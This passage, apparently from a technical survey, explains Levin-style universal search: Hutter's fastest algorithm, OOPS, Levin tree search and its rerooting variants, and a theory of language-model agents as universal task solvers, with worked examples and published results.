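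### Why a short program can be nearly the fastest

Fast programs are often long because they treat special cases separately or contain large tables. Surprisingly, Hutter's second theorem shows that for any program provably equivalent to p*, there is a very short program that is at most 5 times slower, apart from the usual constants.

The construction starts M from p′, the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, instead of from p* itself. The rest of M, including the proof generator and the schedule, has a fixed length. If that part takes 10,000 bits and p′ takes 500, the resulting 10,500-bit program will match the speed of a cleverly optimised million-bit program to within a factor of 5 on large enough inputs. It finds the clever method again in every run instead of storing it, and c_p includes the time this takes.

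In 2000 Hutter stated that this short program is provably equivalent to p*. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the equivalence is not provable, and Hutter dropped the word "provably" from the theorem in 2002. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including that a program which always prints 0 agrees with p*. M would accept such a proof, so M is correct only if the system is consistent. A proof within the system that M is correct would therefore also prove that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so M is not among the programs that M can find.

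### Matrix multiplication

Hutter illustrated the first theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The school method computes each of the n² entries separately and takes just under 2n³ arithmetic operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same trick works on blocks of a larger matrix, then on blocks within those blocks and so on, which reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations. (Hutter ruled out Levin search here for lack of a fast checker, though a check that uses random numbers takes only about n² operations, if a tiny chance of error is acceptable.)

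The theorem guarantees that M, starting from the school method, takes at most five times as long as Strassen's method, plus the constants. M has no advantage over running Strassen's method directly, but the guarantee also covers methods that nobody has discovered. Hutter did not know whether some method takes only d·n² log n steps for a constant d. If one existed and had the required proof, M would take at most 5d·n² log n steps plus a constant.

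The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to. Decades of work had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the lower bound concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. For every n of at least 2, such a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. This exceeds d·n² log n for any constant d once n is large enough, so no arithmetic circuit can achieve the running time that Hutter considered.

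The upper bound determines what M can achieve. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) constructs an explicit method that takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) integer operations for every γ > 0. Like Strassen's method, it repeats one fixed scheme on smaller and smaller blocks. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves the upper bound for every field, including the field with only the elements 0 and 1. Hutter proposed that field for this example to avoid complications with large numbers.

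Each choice of γ gives a different method with its own constants, and Hutter's theorem compares the single program M with all of them. So for every γ > 0, M's running time is at most some constant times n^(9/4+γ), which makes its exponent at most 9/4. This was already true when Hutter described M in 2000, though nobody could have known it. The theorem compares M with other programs, but finding out how fast those programs are takes separate mathematical work.

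The conclusion holds even if no one has written down a fast method. OpenAI first proved the upper bound in October 2026 without constructing an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an analysis of that month's results, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". But an exponent of 9/4 implies that suitable block schemes exist, and multiplying out a scheme's formulas proves that it works. Such a proof therefore exists, and process A would eventually reach it.

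The lower bound, however, doesn't apply to every program M could find. A program on a universal machine can inspect individual bits or look up results in a table, which an arithmetic circuit cannot. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a program that uses these operations and takes n² log n steps on matrices of zeros and ones.

M is still not useful for multiplying matrices. Pass describes even the explicit algorithm as "galactic", meaning that its constants are enormous, and M must also spend time finding the proof. If the proof has 1,000 bits, then for all matrices with fewer than about 10^102 rows, C completes the school method before A finds the proof.

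### Chedid's simpler variant

Chedid proposed a simplified version of M with a single loop and a budget t that doubles each round. In each round, the procedure examines all proofs of up to log₂ t bits, computes the time limits they establish, and runs the best program found so far for up to t steps. Chedid gives its running time as O(l(f)²)·t_p(x), with no large additive constant, where f is the proof for program p.

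This bound is wrong. Suppose p takes 1,000 steps and its proof has 1,000 bits. The formula then gives about 10^9 steps, if the hidden constant is 1. But the procedure doesn't check proofs of 1,000 bits until its budget reaches 2^1000, so it cannot find p in fewer than about 10^301 steps. The error comes from assuming that the procedure stops at a budget T no larger than t_p(x). For small inputs, it won't have found the proof by then.

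The factor l(f)² is also wrong. Each round examines proofs of every length up to log₂ t, but Chedid counts them all as being as long as f. Most of them have nearly log₂ t bits, so the same calculation gives a factor of (log₂ T)², which grows with the running time. With both corrections, the procedure takes O(T·(log₂ T)²) steps, where T is at most about twice the largest of t_p(x), l(f)·2^(l(f)) and 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))·time_{t_p}(x).

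This guarantee is weaker than Hutter's for large inputs because the proof search grows with the budget and, under the corrected calculation, can take up a growing share of each round. In M, the proof search never gets more than a tenth of the time.

### Looking for a better method while using the current one

M starts with the method it has and reserves a fixed 20 percent of its time for finding a better one, so it doesn't have to decide how long to search before starting. If the search never succeeds, the work takes 25 percent longer than it would have otherwise, but a successful search can save an arbitrarily large amount of time on large inputs. This seems a good argument for always spending some time looking for better methods, at least for a solver that is likely to face many large problems and can wait for the benefits.

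The theorem offers little guidance on how much time to spend searching. The same proof works whether A and B together receive 1 percent or 50 percent of the computing time, though the constants differ. M cannot detect when it has found the best program, so it keeps searching until C finishes. It uses the same shares for a problem that takes a second as for one that takes a century. A sensible person would spend less of the time searching on the shorter problem, because the possible saving is small.

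Like Levin search, M follows a fixed schedule and has no reason to seek power. It also does not explore by trying out actions. If p* controls a robot, M gives the robot the same commands as p*, including any dangerous ones.

M is more selective than Levin search about which programs it runs, and it has no checker that could be flawed. C runs only p* and programs that are provably equivalent to it. So if the formal system is sound, any error in M's answer is also an error in p*. But the proofs cover only a program's output and running time. On a real computer with a network connection, they would not rule out a program that gives the right answer and also sends messages.

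The algorithm requires a formal description of the right answer, and Hutter writes that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. Nobody has a formal specification of a good essay or a fair settlement, so there is no p* that other programs could be proved equivalent to. To act well in an unknown world, an agent also needs facts it hasn't observed yet, which searching through proofs cannot reveal. Hutter's AIXItl, discussed in a later section, uses proofs differently.

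## Search that learns where to look: OOPS and Levin tree search

The bound for Levin search contains the factor 2^(l(p)) because the search divides its time among programs according to their length. Length is a reasonable guide for a solver with no experience, but a solver that has handled similar problems can do better by giving larger shares to programs that resemble earlier successes. If program p gets a share P(p) of the time, the factor becomes 1/P(p).

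Suppose programs are strings of instructions from a set of 64, all equally likely, and the solution is eight instructions long. Its probability is 64^(-8), so the factor is 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14. Now suppose the solution uses only three different instructions and experience has raised the probability of each to 1/4. The factor falls to 4^8, or 65,536.

### Adaptive Levin search

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) used this idea in adaptive Levin search. Whenever the search solves a problem, the method makes the successful program more probable and starts the next search with the new probabilities. With a restricted set of programs, it solved some small, partially observable tasks that standard learning methods of the time could not.

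Because probabilities must sum to 1, making some instructions more likely makes others less likely. In the example above, the three favored instructions take up 3/4, which leaves 1/244 for each of the other 61. If the next problem needs eight of those, the search takes about 45,000 times longer than it would without learning. Schmidhuber and colleagues added a procedure that undoes changes if faster reward has not followed them in the long run. The size of each change still depends on a learning rate that somebody has to choose, and no theorem limits the damage from a bad choice.

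### OOPS: freezing programs that worked

*Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposes a method that does limit the damage, called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS). When OOPS finds a program that solves a task, it freezes the program so that later programs can read it but not overwrite it. Later programs can call the frozen code or run an edited copy of it.

To find one program that solves a whole series of tasks, OOPS proceeds as follows:

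```
for task n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    T := 2
    repeat until task n is solved:
        spend up to T/2 on the latest solver and its extensions,
            testing them on task n only
        spend up to T/2 on fresh programs,
            testing them on all tasks 1 to n
        T := 2 · T
    freeze the successful program
```

Extensions of the latest solver don't need testing on the old tasks, because the added code never runs on those tasks. OOPS runs each program while still writing it, and adds an instruction only when execution continues past the end of the existing code. The latest solver finishes the old tasks without going past its own end. A fresh program hasn't been tested on the old tasks, so it must solve all n.

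The guarantee resembles that of Levin search. If program p solves the current tasks in k steps, OOPS needs at most 8k/P(p) steps, according to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. Dividing the time between extensions and fresh programs, doubling the budget, and restoring the memory each contribute a factor of 2. (With the worst-case count for doubling from the section on Levin search, the total is 16.) P(p) now depends on the frozen code. A long program can be quite probable if most of it is an old solver that it can call with a few instructions.

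If the old solutions are useless, OOPS loses little, since it spends half of its time on fresh programs. But the store of old solutions gets harder to use as it grows, because a program needs more instructions to compute the address of the right piece.

Levin search also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, each program has to leave the memory as it found it, or it would corrupt the next test. OOPS therefore explores programs as branches of a tree. It runs a partial program and saves the old value of each memory cell on a stack before the cell first changes. When the program has used up its share of time, OOPS restores the saved values, goes back one instruction and tries another. Restoring takes at most about as long as the run.

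A partial program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. Some of the programs OOPS tests are therefore, in effect, new search methods, and OOPS allocates time to them by the same rule as to any other program.

### The Towers of Hanoi

In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, over a billion for 30 disks, but a short program that calls itself can generate it for any n. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, planning software of the time tended to fail above 15 disks because it searched through sequences of moves instead of programs that generate them.

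OOPS also failed at first. With 71 instructions to choose from, it could not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier problem, writing n ones followed by n twos. Each problem came as 30 tasks, and task n was to solve every size up to n. The instruction set grew to 73.

| Stage reached | Total steps | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| General solver for ones and twos, found at n = 6 | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days |
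| Remaining 24 tasks with ones and twos | 20,000 more | 20 milliseconds more |
| Hanoi with two disks | 260 billion | over 1 day |
| General Hanoi solver, found at three disks | 541 billion | 3 days |
| Hanoi up to 30 disks | 679 billion | 4 days |

The Hanoi solver is ten instructions long. The first three raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier solver, including those for building a procedure that calls itself. The other seven then build the Hanoi procedure without calling the earlier solver, which would be no use for moving disks. The whole program has a probability of 9.3 × 10^(-11), whereas the last seven instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^(-14) without the boost. In terms of Levin search, the boost reduced the solution from about 44 bits to about 33, although it made the program longer. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about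 1,000 times faster, the difference between several years and a few days.

This is good evidence that reuse can work, but Schmidhuber supplied a lot of the knowledge himself. He chose the training problem, provided instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of pegs, and made the most relevant instructions more probable before each set of tasks. He also calculated that OOPS could have solved the ten-disk problem within an hour without training if the language had contained only the seven instructions that the Hanoi procedure needs, so a person who knows the answer can still choose a better prior than the one OOPS learned.

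The order of the tasks also matters. OOPS does not invent easier practice problems, and a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the final task alone. Each step in the series must also be small. Schmidhuber estimates that for a program that takes 10^20 steps to run, a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200 bits in a minute, but finding an additional 300 bits would take centuries.

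Freezing has a further disadvantage if the checker is faulty. When the checker accepts a wrong answer, Levin search returns it and stops, but OOPS also freezes the program that produced it and spends half its time on the next task testing extensions of that program. Later programs can also copy the code that exploited the flaw, which makes similar wrong answers more probable on later tasks whose checkers have the same flaw.

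### Levin tree search

OOPS learned from 60 tasks by storing code. A neural network can learn from many thousands of examples, but it usually outputs a probability for each possible next move rather than a distribution over programs. Orseau, Lelis and colleagues adapted Levin search to this case in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018). Their method, Levin tree search, solves puzzles in which every move has a known and certain result.

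The starting position is the root of a tree, and each node is a sequence of moves. The policy assigns each move a probability, and π(n) is the product of the probabilities along the path to node n. The number of nodes on that path, including the root and n, is d(n). Levin tree search always expands the candidate node with the lowest d(n)/π(n). It checks whether that node is a solution and, if not, adds its children to the list of candidates. Here π(n) replaces 2^(-l(p)), and d(n) replaces the running time.

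In an example puzzle, the two possible moves are left and right, and the solution is right, then left. The policy gives left a probability of 0.6 at the start, 0.5 after a left move, and 0.9 after a right move.

| Moves | π(n) | d(n) | Cost | Order of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (root) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 0.6 | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| right | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| right, left (solution) | 0.36 | 3 | 8.3 | 4 |
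| left, left | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | not reached |
| left, right | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | not reached |
| right, right | 0.04 | 3 | 75 | not reached |

The search finds the solution at the fourth expansion, even though the policy favored the wrong first move. A depth-first search that always tried the more probable move first would explore everything below "left" before turning back. If that part of the tree had 20 levels, it would contain about a million nodes.

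The solution's cost, 8.3, is also an upper limit on the number of expansions. To see why, let c be the lowest cost of any solution. Costs only rise along a path, so by the time the search reaches that solution, every node it has expanded costs at most c. These nodes form a smaller tree. Each of them lies on the path to one of this tree's leaves, the nodes where it ends, and the path to a leaf n contains d(n) nodes. Since d(n) ≤ c·π(n), the number of expansions N satisfies

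$$N \;\le\; \sum_{\text{leaves } n} d(n) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{leaves } n} c\,\pi(n) \;\le\; c .$$

The last step is the Kraft inequality with moves instead of bits, since no leaf lies on the path to another.

The bound depends heavily on the policy. If a solution takes 100 moves and the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.99, the search is guaranteed to succeed within about 276 expansions. At 0.9 the bound is 3.8 million, and at 0.5 it is about 10^32.

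Orseau and colleagues show that a search can fail completely if it always expands the most probable node and ignores depth. Suppose the first move to the left, with probability 1/2, leads into an endless corridor with no further choices. Every node in the corridor has probability 1/2, so the search would never reach a solution elsewhere whose probability is 1/4. With depth in the formula, the corridor's nodes have values of 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the search expands the node with the lowest value first. If the solution is two moves from the root, its value is 12, so the search reaches it after a handful of steps in the corridor.

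A policy can also give the right move a probability near zero. One remedy is to average it with a uniform policy, which gives every move the same probability. If the two policies have equal weight, the resulting bound is at most twice the better of their individual bounds.

Levin tree search can be slow even when there are many solutions. Suppose each node has two equally probable moves and half of all nodes at depth 30 are solutions. The search still expands about a billion nodes, because it works through the shallower ones first, whereas playing 30 random moves succeeds half the time. For such puzzles, Orseau and colleagues propose a second algorithm, LubyTS, which samples moves from the policy and restarts after 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, … moves, so it works without being given the solution depth.

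### Results on Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Orseau and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each, using a neural network as the policy. They also ran LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner, for comparison.

| Method | Levels solved | Nodes expanded |
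|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search, uniform policy | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sample from the learned policy | 669 | 0.09 million |
| 200 samples from the learned policy | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search, learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| The same, with 1% uniform policy mixed in | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

Uniform search, limited to 100,000 expansions per level, solved 88 of the 1,000 levels. With a learned policy in place of the uniform one, the search solved all 1,000. A single attempt with the learned policy and no search failed on a third of them.

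LAMA expanded fewer nodes overall, mainly because of two levels. On the other 998, Levin tree search needed about 2.7 million expansions and LAMA about 3.1 million. The network had learned only from the easiest 65 percent of levels, which it could solve without search, so it gave poor guidance on the hardest ones. Mixing in 1 percent of the uniform policy improved results on those levels but made them slightly worse on easy ones.

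Later work trains the policy on the results of the search. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) describes the procedure, called Bootstrap. It starts with a random network and searches each training problem with a limit on expansions. The network then learns from the solutions, which makes harder problems solvable in the next round. If a round produces no new solutions, Bootstrap raises the limit. Unlike OOPS, Bootstrap does not need a teacher to order the tasks, as long as it can solve some of them at the start.

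### Starting again from promising places

Levin tree search multiplies the policy's probabilities along a path. If a puzzle has four stages and the policy has one chance in 100 of getting through each, it has one chance in 100 million of solving the whole puzzle. A person would notice that they had finished the first stage and concentrate on continuing from there.

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) introduces √LTS, pronounced "root-LTS", which in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every node it visits. A function called the rerooter gives each node a weight, and each search gets a share of the time proportional to the weight of its starting node. If all the weight is on the root, √LTS is ordinary Levin tree search.

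Choose any series of nodes n₁, n₂, … on the path from the root to the solution. Let C(nᵢ → nᵢ₊₁) be the cost of getting from one to the next, which is the sum of 1/π over the nodes in between and the endpoint, with probabilities counted from nᵢ. If wᵢ is the weight of nᵢ and W the total weight of all nodes visited before the solution, the number of steps T satisfies

$$T \;\le\; 1+\max_i \;\frac{W}{w_i}\; C(n_i \to n_{i+1}).$$

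The bound depends on the number of steps the hardest stage takes, whereas the bound for ordinary Levin tree search depends on the product of the step counts of all the stages. Ignoring the small effect of depth, each stage in the example takes 100 steps. If the rerooter gives weight 1 to the starts of the four stages and 0 to everything else, then W = 4 and the solution takes about 400 steps instead of 100 million. In general, if Levin tree search takes time T, rerooting at q points takes O(q·T^(1/q)) in the best case. Here q = 4, and the fourth root of 100 million is 100.

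Building a rerooter this good would require knowing in advance which nodes lead to the solution. If the rerooter also gives weight 1 to 96 misleading nodes, W rises to 100 and the limit to 10,000 steps, still far below 100 million. But if nearly every node looks promising, W grows as fast as the search, and √LTS may never find the solution. To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues give the kth promising node a weight of 1/k. A million such nodes then have a total weight below 15, and √LTS is slower than Levin tree search by at most a logarithmic factor.

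They illustrate the method on one Sokoban level, which they designed themselves, with a simple handmade policy. The bound for Levin tree search is about 196 million steps. With a rerooter that adds weight whenever a box lands on a marked square, the search solved the level in 1,853 steps. The comparison somewhat favors the rerooter, because it sets a worst-case limit against an actual run.

### Rerooters that learn

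Whoever designs a rerooter by hand must know what progress looks like. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to derive the weights automatically. One rerooter groups positions into densely connected clusters, such as those in one room, and gives more weight to nodes in small clusters. When the search enters a new room, the cluster is small, so it gets a larger share of the time. The other rerooter uses a neural network's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. A hybrid adds the two weights.

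The researchers trained each method with Bootstrap and tested it on new problems from four puzzles. In BoulderDash the player collects diamonds and keys, and in CraftWorld the player turns raw materials into products. The table compares the average number of expansions per problem for the hybrid, Levin tree search, and weighted A*, an older method guided only by estimated distance.

| Puzzle | Weighted A* | Levin tree search | √LTS, hybrid |
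|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 481 | 195,451 (10 of 100 solved) | 93 |
| CraftWorld | 1,888 | 306,224 | 1,348 |
| Sokoban | 1,201 | 1,914 | 1,736 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 180,381 | 217 | 56 |

The hybrid was never far behind the best method, while each of the older two did very badly on at least one puzzle. Some of the largest gaps reflect unfinished training. Each method had a million seconds of computing time for training, and those that ran out had networks that had learned little. Weighted A* won on Sokoban, where the differences are small. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban positions don't form clear clusters.

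Rerooting was also more robust when Tuero and colleagues made BoulderDash harder by filling more of each level with dirt, which the player can dig through but which is irrelevant to the solution. A rival method, in which a network generates explicit intermediate goals, solved only 11 of 10,000 training problems once dirt covered 30 percent of a level. The hybrid still solved 9,990 at 50 percent. They attribute the rival method's failure to its network using its capacity to reproduce the dirt.

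The rerooter based only on distance often matched or beat the hybrid. It was less reliable in puzzles with dead ends, where a position can look close to the goal but be unsolvable.

### Searching over a language model's thoughts

A language model already assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so it can serve as the policy without further training. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to trees of "thoughts", which are short pieces of text such as one step in a plan. Each node is the question plus the thoughts so far. At each expansion, the model generates up to three possible next thoughts, and their probabilities determine where the search continues. Other methods have the model rate each thought, which takes extra queries.

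The researchers limited the number of thoughts the model could generate and counted a thought twice if the method also needed a rating for it. They tested four small open models on rearranging blocks, logical deduction and sorting five numbers. They mainly compared Levin tree search with a depth-first search that follows the best-rated thought, and set the budget high enough for the depth-first search to finish every problem. At that budget, Levin tree search was at least as accurate in every case. With the largest model (8 billion parameters), it solved 70.4 percent of the deduction problems, against 49.0 percent for depth-first search. On block problems that take four steps, the figures were 28.6 and 19.0 percent, and on sorting both methods scored 47 percent. At one smaller budget, depth-first search did slightly better on the four-step block problems, because it commits early and finishes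 sooner.

Pendurkar and Sharon also prove a version of the bound, but it covers only the answers that survive the sampling and guarantees little at budgets this small. Suppose an answer has five thoughts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. The answer's probability is then about 1 in 38,000, and the bound is about 226,000 expansions. With three thoughts per node and five levels, the whole tree has only 364 nodes, so the evidence for the method here is its accuracy rather than the theorem.

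The search also doesn't check whether an answer is correct before stopping. It stops at the first node that the model marks as a complete answer, and the researchers check that answer only afterwards, to measure accuracy. The bound therefore limits the time to reach an answer, whether or not it is correct. Levin's original guarantee was for correct answers. To recover it, the search would have to test each finished answer and continue if the test failed.

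A setting called temperature controls how closely the search follows the model's probabilities by sharpening or flattening them. In Pendurkar and Sharon's tests, a very low temperature made the search behave like depth-first search, and a high one made it spread its effort almost evenly. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 gave the best final accuracy.

### Where the guarantees stop

Learning reduces the factor 1/P(p) for problems like those in training, but the bounds do not include the computation used in training. On BoulderDash levels with 10 percent dirt, the hybrid rerooter needed 18.7 million expansions to learn. The theory also does not guarantee that the learned policy will suit the next problem. If the policy suits it poorly, the factor can be as large as in Levin search, or larger.

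Levin tree search also requires an exact model of what each move does. Orseau and colleagues say their 2018 algorithms could be extended to games of chance if the probabilities are known, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know them.

Finally, all these methods assume that the search can always return to an earlier state. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner cannot get it out, but the search can continue from another node. A search over a language model's thoughts can also backtrack, as long as the thoughts are only text. If a thought triggers an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, removing the thought from the tree does not undo the action.

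An agent could search inside a model of the world, which it can reset at will, and act only afterwards. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* sketches such an agent with two copies of OOPS. In each cycle, one copy searches for a program that better predicts what the agent will observe, and the other uses the best predictor so far to search for actions that lead to high reward. The agent then takes one real action. Schmidhuber left open whether this is a near-optimal use of computing time. If the predictor wrongly implies that a robot can drive down stairs unharmed to reach a reward at the bottom, a more thorough search makes the robot more likely to try.

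## Language-model agents as universal problem solvers

A language model solves a problem by writing out a chain of thought one token at a time, choosing each token partly at random. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, extends the theory of Levin search to such systems. It assumes that a checker can test proposed answers. Even an untrained solver can then find a right answer, if there is one, given enough time, so training is valuable only because it saves time.

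### Chains of thought in place of programs

Achille and Soatto treat the solver as a stochastic dynamical system, a set of states with probabilities for moving from one to the next. A language model's state is its internal activity after reading the text so far, and each new token leads to another state. A chain of thought h has a length T(h) in tokens and a probability ν(h), the product of its tokens' probabilities. An ordinary computer is the special case in which every step has probability 1.

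The average length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of a solver's speed. Suppose the only way to find a 40-bit password is to try the possibilities. One solver tries them all in order, which takes up to 2^40 steps. Another guesses the first 30 bits at random and tries all 1,024 endings. Its runs are short, but only one in 2^30 succeeds, so it is no faster overall.

The average running time can also be far higher than the time needed to get an answer. If a solver finishes in 100 steps 99 percent of the time and otherwise loops forever, its average running time is infinite, but restarting it every 100 steps until it finishes produces an answer in about 101 steps on average.

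Achille and Soatto's *proper time* corrects both errors by dividing length by probability:

$$\tau(x\Rightarrow a)=\min_{h}\frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)},$$

where the minimum is over all chains of thought that lead from problem x to answer a. Both password solvers have a proper time of 2^40, and the solver that sometimes loops has one of about 101. Levin tree search ranks nodes by the same ratio, so its bound shows that an ordinary computer can find the answer in a number of steps close to the proper time.

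A universal solver then only needs to draw a program A with probability m(A) and run it on the problem. Drawing A at random multiplies the proper time by 1/m(A). If m(A) is 2^(-l(A)), the result is Levin's bound, up to a constant for simulating A.

For real language models, the proper time of a single chain is extremely long. A chain of 10,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10^(-458). But many differently worded chains reach the same answer, so Achille and Soatto also define a version that combines them. It is the lowest value of t/F(t), where F(t) is the probability that a run succeeds within t tokens. If one run in ten succeeds within 10,000 tokens, this version is at most 100,000. They prove their main theorems for single chains and say that the results extend to the combined version.

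### Shared information as speed

Let ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h), the number of bits needed to encode the solution h using the model's probabilities. Finding h then takes a proper time of T(h)·2^(ℓ(h)). Training on data D changes ℓ(h) to ℓ(h|D) but leaves the length of h the same, so T(h) cancels when we compare the two times:

$$\log_2\frac{\tau(h)}{\tau(h\mid D)}=\ell(h)-\ell(h\mid D)=I_\nu(h:D).$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits that training saves in describing the solution, which Achille and Soatto call the algorithmic information shared by the solution and the data. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and takes 50 bits to describe before training and 30 bits afterwards. The 20 shared bits make the search 2^20 (about a million) times faster. At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 3.6 years before training and less than two minutes afterwards.

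A prompt has the same effect as training data. Ten bits of relevant hints make the search 1,024 times faster, and a complete plan cuts the search time to the time needed to carry it out.

The theorem nearly restates the definition, because proper time already includes the probability of the solution. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that it follows from simple algebra. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training helps, because training on misleading data can make the right solution less probable, in which case the shared information is negative.

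To find the best speed-up any learner could achieve, they replace the model with an ideal compressor, so that ℓ(h) becomes the Kolmogorov complexity of h.

### How much there is to learn

Suppose the training data and the new task come independently from the same source, q. The data can then help with the task only through the information it contains about q. The logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes q, apart from small terms and rare coincidences. If K(q) is 30 bits, no amount of data can make the search more than about a billion times faster.

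If solutions came from the universal prior, which favors short programs and takes only a few lines to define, there would be almost nothing to learn. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning to solve problems is most useful in a complex world, whereas theories of learning usually treat simplicity as an advantage. The bound on the speed-up is very loose in practice. A source that takes 2,000 characters to describe has about 16,000 bits, so the bound would allow a speed-up of 2^16,000.

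Human text may have no such ceiling. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, two neighboring stretches of n tokens share an amount of information that grows like n^β, with β at about 0.8 for natural language. This would happen if texts kept referring to an endless supply of fixed facts, a few of them often and most of them rarely. Achille and Soatto assume a generalised version of the law and derive the speed-up from training on n tokens, when n is much larger than the length of the solution:

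$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})\approx T(h)^{\beta}-\beta\,\frac{T(h)}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, the first term is about 1,585 bits, which is the most that any amount of training could save. They estimate that such solutions require about 100,000 training tokens, for which the formula gives 785 bits, about half of the maximum. They call their estimate a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, which has to see a fact several times before identifying it as useful.

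These figures are rough because the derivation sets an unknown constant to 1. They also depend on β = 0.8, which comes from measurements on ordinary text, and solutions to hard problems may not follow the same law.

### Brute force when time is free

Suppose developers reward a model only for correct answers and give it unlimited computing time. The model could earn the maximum reward by running universal search on every problem. It would have to be able to run arbitrary programs, but it wouldn't need to learn anything else from its training data. Achille and Soatto call such a system a "savant".

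If an untrained search takes 2^50 steps and the limit is 2^30, the model must learn at least 20 bits about the solution. If the limit rises to 2^40, 10 bits are enough, and at 2^50 the model needs none. They therefore expect that a model with an ever larger time budget may eventually store less information about how to solve problems, even though its accuracy stays perfect.

This is a theoretical prediction with no experimental support. The calculation gives the minimum a model must learn, and training may well teach it more. If an untrained search needs 2^1000 steps to solve a problem, no feasible amount of computation would make learning unnecessary.

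Achille and Soatto recommend subtracting a time penalty from the reward. The penalty encourages the model to learn, but it can also favor shortcuts. In their example, an animal may do better to memorize how fast a feather falls than to work it out from the laws of physics, although the memorized speed is wrong in a vacuum. If a reliable checker catches the wrong answer, a bad shortcut only wastes time, but an agent without such a checker may act on that answer.

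### When to stop looking for a better answer

Many problems have better and worse answers, and the solver doesn't know how good the best one is. Let R* be the best reward so far, T the time spent and λ the penalty per unit of time. Achille and Soatto's solver tries to maximise R* − λT, so it must decide what to try next and when to stop.

They use the solution to an economic puzzle called Pandora's box, which Martin Weitzman published in 1979. Each closed box contains a random reward R and costs c to open, and the player keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman gave each box an index z, defined by

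$$\mathbb{E}[\max(R-z,\,0)]=c.$$

A box's index is the reward in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The best strategy is to repeatedly open the unopened box with the highest index, and to stop once the reward in hand is at least as high as every remaining index.

Suppose that one line of reasoning is certain to lead to an answer worth 60 points, and another has an even chance of leading to an answer worth 100 points or nothing. Each costs 10 points to follow. The safe line has an index of 50, since 60 − 50 = 10, and the risky line has an index of 80, since half of 100 − 80 is 10. The solver should therefore start with the risky line, even though its average reward is lower. If the risky line succeeds, the solver stops; otherwise it follows the safe line. The solver nets 65 points on average, compared with at most 60 if it starts with the safe line.

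For a language model, opening a box means extending a chain of thought. An extension of the rule for opening boxes covers cases where some boxes become available only after others have been opened. The rule is optimal if the solver knows the distribution of rewards in advance and the boxes are independent. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in practice. For example, attempts to prove a false conjecture are not independent, because they will all fail. Achille and Soatto say the rule usually still works well, but the solver has to learn to forecast its own chances of success.

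The solver in this model chooses only which line of reasoning to extend. It would benefit from a lower price of time, but its choices cannot change that price, so the model does not predict power-seeking. The model also doesn't cover dangerous exploration well. Achille and Soatto say their results also apply to agents in the physical world, where the checker might be the agent's survival, but an agent that fails such a check cannot try again.

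### What each result assumes

| Result | Needs a checker? | Main further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Universal solver | Yes | None beyond computability |
| Speed-up equals shared information | Yes, to turn a solution's probability into search time | None |
| Speed-up limited by the source's complexity | Yes | New tasks come from the same source as the training data |
| Speed-up grows with solution length and training data | Yes | Generalised Hilberg scaling |
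| Brute force without learning | Yes | Time costs nothing |
| Pandora's box stopping rule | A score for each answer | Known, independent reward distributions |

The theory does not cover tasks where the agent must also learn what counts as a good answer, as Hernández-Orallo also points out.

### Do language models approximate universal induction?

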